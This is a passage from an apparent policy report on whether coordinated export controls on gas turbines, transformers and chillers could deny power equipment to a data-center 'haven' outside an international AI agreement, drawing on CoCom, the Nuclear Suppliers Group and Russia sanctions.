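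For turbines, *S* is about 67 GW. A 1 GW site that runs entirely on gas needs spare turbines to use while others are being repaired. A reasonable allowance is 30%, so *D* is 1.3 GW.

| Share of world capacity that refuses | Capacity left for the haven to approach | Amount other buyers must hold on to |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (about the share of the three largest companies) | 22.8 GW | 21.5 GW, or 94% |
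| 90% | 6.7 GW | 5.4 GW, or 81% |
| 95% | 3.4 GW | 2.1 GW, or 61% |
| 98.1% | 1.3 GW | Almost none |

If no other buyer competed for the remaining turbines and the haven needed everything in one year, suppliers with more than 98% of world capacity would have to refuse to sell to it. If it built the site over three years, it would need only about 0.4 GW a year, and the required share would rise above 99%.

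In 2026 other buyers are competing, which makes *B* large, but a haven can pay them to wait. Jiang cites a forecast that turbines will cost about $600 per kilowatt by 2027. At that price, 1.3 GW of turbines would cost $780 million, and paying double would add $780 million to a project whose chips cost tens of billions.

A friendly government could also move the haven to the front of the queue. If a holdout country builds 5 GW of turbines a year and has two years of orders, the haven's 1.3 GW is about three months' production. Going first would cut the haven's wait for all its turbines from more than two years to about three months, and every other customer would wait about three months longer.

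Export controls did not cause the queue for turbines, and data centers inside an AI agreement would have to wait too. A refusal might not make the haven wait longer. In April 2026 Shanghai Electric was fully booked through 2027 and was taking orders for 2028. A few months later, the earliest date Mitsubishi offered was 2031. If Mitsubishi turned the haven away and a Chinese company agreed to supply it, the haven could get less efficient turbines several years sooner.

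Supplier countries could raise *B* by buying the holdout's turbines themselves, much as Britain and the United States bought Spanish and Portuguese tungsten during the Second World War to keep it from Germany. If suppliers with 90% of world capacity had already refused to sell to the haven, the most they would have to buy is 5.4 GW a year. At $600 per kilowatt, that would cost about $3.2 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. Buying the turbines would fail if the holdout's government wanted the haven to have them and was not just selling to the highest bidder.

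#### Transformers

Rystad Energy expects transformer factories with a capacity of nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) to open in 2026. Total world capacity must be greater than these additions, so 200 GVA is a safe minimum for *S*. One GVA of transformer capacity carries roughly 1 GW, but a self-powered 1 GW site might need 3 GVA, because it needs transformers to raise the voltage from the generators, others to lower it again, and some spares.

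On these figures, countries with at least 98.5% of the world's capacity would have to refuse to supply the haven, and the share is probably more than 99% because the 200 GVA estimate is so low. If China had half the capacity and didn't join the refusal, it could make at least 100 GVA a year, more than 30 times what the haven needs. Even if China joined, the haven could try Turkey or India. Spare factory capacity also makes *B* smaller than it is for turbines, so the haven would have less need to outbid other buyers.

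American policy may soon make *B* smaller still. An August 2026 executive order lets the Energy Department prohibit imports of Chinese equipment for the bulk power system, and Orrick's *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026) says the detailed rules are due by December 24. Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* (2026) expects data centers to feel most of the effect, because they have been buying Chinese transformers to avoid long waits. It is unclear, though, how far the order covers them. If American data centers stop buying from China, Chinese factories will have more large transformers to sell to other buyers, including a haven.

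#### Cooling

Of the three kinds of equipment, cooling is the least promising for joint controls. A large chiller removes about 5 MW of heat, so a 1 GW site needs around 200. American, Japanese, South Korean, European and Chinese companies all make chillers of that size for airports, hospitals and office towers. World production is far larger than one site's needs, so nearly every manufacturer would have to refuse to sell to the haven. A haven could also do without most of its chillers, since many liquid-cooled servers can run on water warm enough for ordinary fans to cool in all but the hottest weather. It would then need a lot of pipes, pumps and radiators, which are even easier to buy.

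### Keeping one country from taking another's order

If one manufacturer refuses to sell to the haven, it will ask another. To deal with the same problem, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments coordinate their nuclear exports, has members notify each other when they refuse a license for a dual-use item on the group's list. A member that then receives an application for essentially the same sale should consult the government that refused before approving it. The second government can't claim it didn't know about the refusal, but it can still approve the sale.

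The Wassenaar Arrangement has a weaker version for its dual-use list. A member that approves a sale that another member has refused in the past three years only has to tell the group within 60 days of the approval. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation is closer to the nuclear model because it requires consultation before approval. The authority that refused has ten working days to say whether it considers the two sales essentially identical.

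These notices also partly solve the secrecy problem. Governments usually treat license applications as confidential business information, and ECRA generally bars BIS from publishing them. Without a notice, Japanese officials might not know that Germany had refused the same utility a license a month earlier.

But a notice that one country has refused a license only helps if the second country requires a license too. If Germany requires one for large transformers and Turkey does not, a Turkish manufacturer never has to apply, so no Turkish official has reason to check Germany's refusal. Supplier countries would therefore need matching license requirements before they could use this system for power equipment. Even then, no notice goes out if a manufacturer declines an order without applying for a license.

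Nuclear denial notices are secret, so it is hard to say how often they have stopped a sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's record on larger, more public sales is mixed. Russia shipped reactor fuel to India in 2001 over the objections of nearly every other member. China joined in 2004 and later built more reactors for Pakistan, arguing that an earlier deal covered them. The group also did not cover exports from non-members such as Malaysia, where a workshop made centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear program in the early 2000s.

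Still, Russia and China both belong to the group, so rival powers that fear the same outcome can at least agree to tell each other which exports they have refused. An AI agreement would need China for the same reason.

### Who pays for a refusal

Refusing a haven would cost the largest turbine companies very little in 2026. An order for 1.3 GW is about 1% of GE Vernova's backlog, and another customer would take the haven's place. This makes it a good time to ask governments for a promise not to sell. The strong demand may not last, since BloombergNEF warns that weaker power demand from AI could leave manufacturers with too many factories. A company with idle workers would lobby much harder for permission to sell.

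The costs would also fall unevenly. Losing a 1.3 GW order would hurt a smaller manufacturer far more than GE Vernova. Chinese companies would also want the order because they need foreign customers to show that their turbines are reliable. Transformer manufacturers design each large unit for a particular customer, so if a government blocks delivery after one is built, the manufacturer may struggle to sell it to anyone else.

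Retaliation could also hurt supplier countries. BloombergNEF lists turbine blades, large forgings and special alloys among the parts of the supply chain that may limit production. According to Jiang, Chinese companies already supply components to GE, Siemens and Mitsubishi. If the three buyers' home governments punished a Chinese manufacturer for supplying the haven, China could slow component deliveries, and everyone would wait longer for turbines.

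In the Cold War, the United States pressed other countries to cooperate by threatening to withdraw aid. The Battle Act of 1951 required the President to stop assistance to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but Presidents regularly made exceptions because cutting off an ally would have done more harm than the sale. For power equipment, members of an AI agreement might do better to promise to buy any turbine or transformer that a manufacturer is barred from delivering. This would cost them little while this equipment is in short supply.

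### CoCom and the uses of a veto

The closest historical model for a joint refusal to sell is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies ran from Paris between 1950 and 1994. By the end, its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of goods that they would not sell to communist countries. For the most sensitive goods, a member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception.

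CoCom required unanimity both to list an item and to export a listed one. One objection could keep an item off the list, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom. But one objection could also block the export of a listed item, a power that Wassenaar members lack. An AI agreement could do the same by listing large turbines and transformers in its original text, when members would presumably be most willing to agree, and requiring unanimous consent for later sales to a haven. The members would need to exempt hospitals and ordinary utilities from that vote, or a single hostile government could leave a town without electricity.

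CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members did not always accept its decisions. During the 1950s they applied stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain thought this pointless, since China could get the goods through the Soviet Union anyway, and in 1957 it announced that it would drop the stricter controls. Most of the other members soon did the same. Suppliers could object to a transformer ban for the same reason if the haven could buy from a neighbor.

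The veto also depended on exporters telling the truth. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine's export papers described a simpler model that needed no approval. The other governments learned of the sale only after the machines were in use. The US Congress later restricted imports from both companies, and Japan increased its penalties and hired more inspectors.

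CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union's access to Western computers and electronics, although Soviet agents stole or bought a good deal of this equipment. CoCom had two advantages that a coalition against a haven would lack. Its members depended on the United States for their defense, and together they made nearly all the advanced equipment they were trying to withhold. They had much less success with ordinary industrial goods. The turbines and compressors in the 1982 pipeline dispute were not on CoCom's lists, so the United States had to act alone.

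### Describing the same goods in every country

Two governments that support the same ban can still restrict different equipment. Japan could act to meet a treaty obligation, while an EU country would have to show a threat to public security if the EU had not imposed sanctions. One might describe a transformer by its capacity in megavolt-amperes and the other by its customs code. Manufacturers and the haven would both look for equipment that only one of the two lists covers.

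Customs codes are easier for governments to share. In 2023 the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan began publishing a common high-priority list of goods that Russia needed for its weapons. By February 2024 it contained 50 six-digit codes, arranged in tiers by importance. Each government kept its own laws and used the list to tell companies, banks and customs officers which shipments to examine first. The list includes network switches and static converters, such as uninterruptible power supplies, but not liquid-filled transformers or industrial gas turbines.

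A list of this kind for a haven could be very short, and governments would not need to agree on why they were acting. They would, however, have to choose the customs codes carefully. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* reports that the United States imported $35.4 billion of "transformers" in 2025, but that is the total for code 8504, which also covers converters and inductors. A ban on all of 8504 would stop laptop chargers, so governments could use code 8504.23 to limit the ban to large liquid-filled transformers.

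The Russian list has had modest results. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 were about 10% below pre-sanctions levels. The list may have made those goods more expensive, and Russia might have bought more without it. But the countries that wrote the list could not make Chinese and Turkish dealers follow it, and a haven would use the same kind of dealer.

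### Goods that travel through a neighbor

Trade under American tariffs offers some evidence of how transformers might be rerouted. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for American manufacturers, found that between 2020 and 2025 China's exports to Vietnam under customs code 8504 grew by about $1.5 billion, while US imports from Vietnam under the same code grew by about $1.4 billion. The group thinks this suggests that Chinese goods are passing through Vietnam to avoid tariffs. It could equally mean that Vietnamese factories are buying Chinese parts and doing real work on them. The customs code is also too broad to show how many large transformers were involved.

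The comparison is better evidence that a country isn't reselling Chinese equipment than that it is. Over the same period, Mexico sold the United States about 90 times as much switchgear as it bought from China, so Mexican factories must have made nearly all of what Mexico sold.

Statistics like these could help officials find a country that was passing on thousands of transformers, but they would be almost useless against a haven that wanted a dozen. Checking each order would work better, because large transformers are custom designs. If a utility in a country next to the haven orders one whose voltages do not match anything on its own grid, the manufacturer's engineers are likely to notice. This check is weaker when the two countries use the same voltages, as neighbors with connected grids often do.

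### Exemptions, and pressure from Washington

The United States has had some success in persuading allies to adopt export controls by offering to exempt their companies from its rules on foreign-made goods. When it extended those rules to goods bound for Russia in February 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) exempted 32 countries on the first day: the 27 members of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. To qualify, a government had to have controls "substantially similar" to the American ones or commit to introducing them.

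The exemption saved companies much paperwork. BIS expected the new rule on foreign-made goods to add 2,000 license applications a year. Exporters in the 32 countries also did not have to count some lightly controlled American parts under the de minimis rule. A version for havens would need to extend this treatment to the EAR99 parts in turbines and transformers if BIS began requiring licenses for them.

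This flexibility is a sensible way to handle differences between national laws. It is harder to know how much the exemption itself achieved, because most of the 32 governments wanted to punish Russia and had planned their sanctions with Washington before the invasion. South Korea is better evidence of its effect, since it adopted matching controls after Washington left it off the first list. An exemption would have little appeal to a government that saw the haven as a harmless customer and doubted that Washington could enforce its rule.

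Washington also has less leverage over transformer manufacturers than over chip companies. It could ban imports from a Korean or Mexican factory that supplied the haven, but the ban would deprive American utilities of transformers they are already waiting for. Wood Mackenzie estimates that the US supply of power transformers falls 15% short of demand in 2026. A threat might still work, because the manufacturers want to keep their American customers. It would be most credible against a small supplier that the United States could easily replace, but the haven could buy from a bigger one.

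In 2026 American lawmakers have been pressing for closer alignment with allies on controls for chipmaking tools. IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026) describes a February letter from a bipartisan group of House members to the secretaries of state and commerce. The group asked for restrictions covering all of China instead of particular companies, limits on parts and servicing, and a briefing within a month on how the administration would get allies to cooperate. One of the group's reasons was that American officials need the host government's help to check who is using equipment after it has arrived, which would apply equally to a haven.

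The lawmakers complain that Dutch sales of advanced lithography machines to China doubled in 2023 and doubled again in 2024. The Netherlands introduced its own controls in September 2023, so even an ally that joins in may leave much of the trade untouched. Only a handful of companies make these machines, whereas a coalition on transformers would have to persuade many more governments, some of which have no quarrel with the haven and have spare factory capacity.

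The State Department also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that works to secure AI supply chains, according to the Climate Leadership Council. Its members could discuss a common list of power equipment. But China, which makes the most transformers, is not a member, so they would still need a separate agreement with it.
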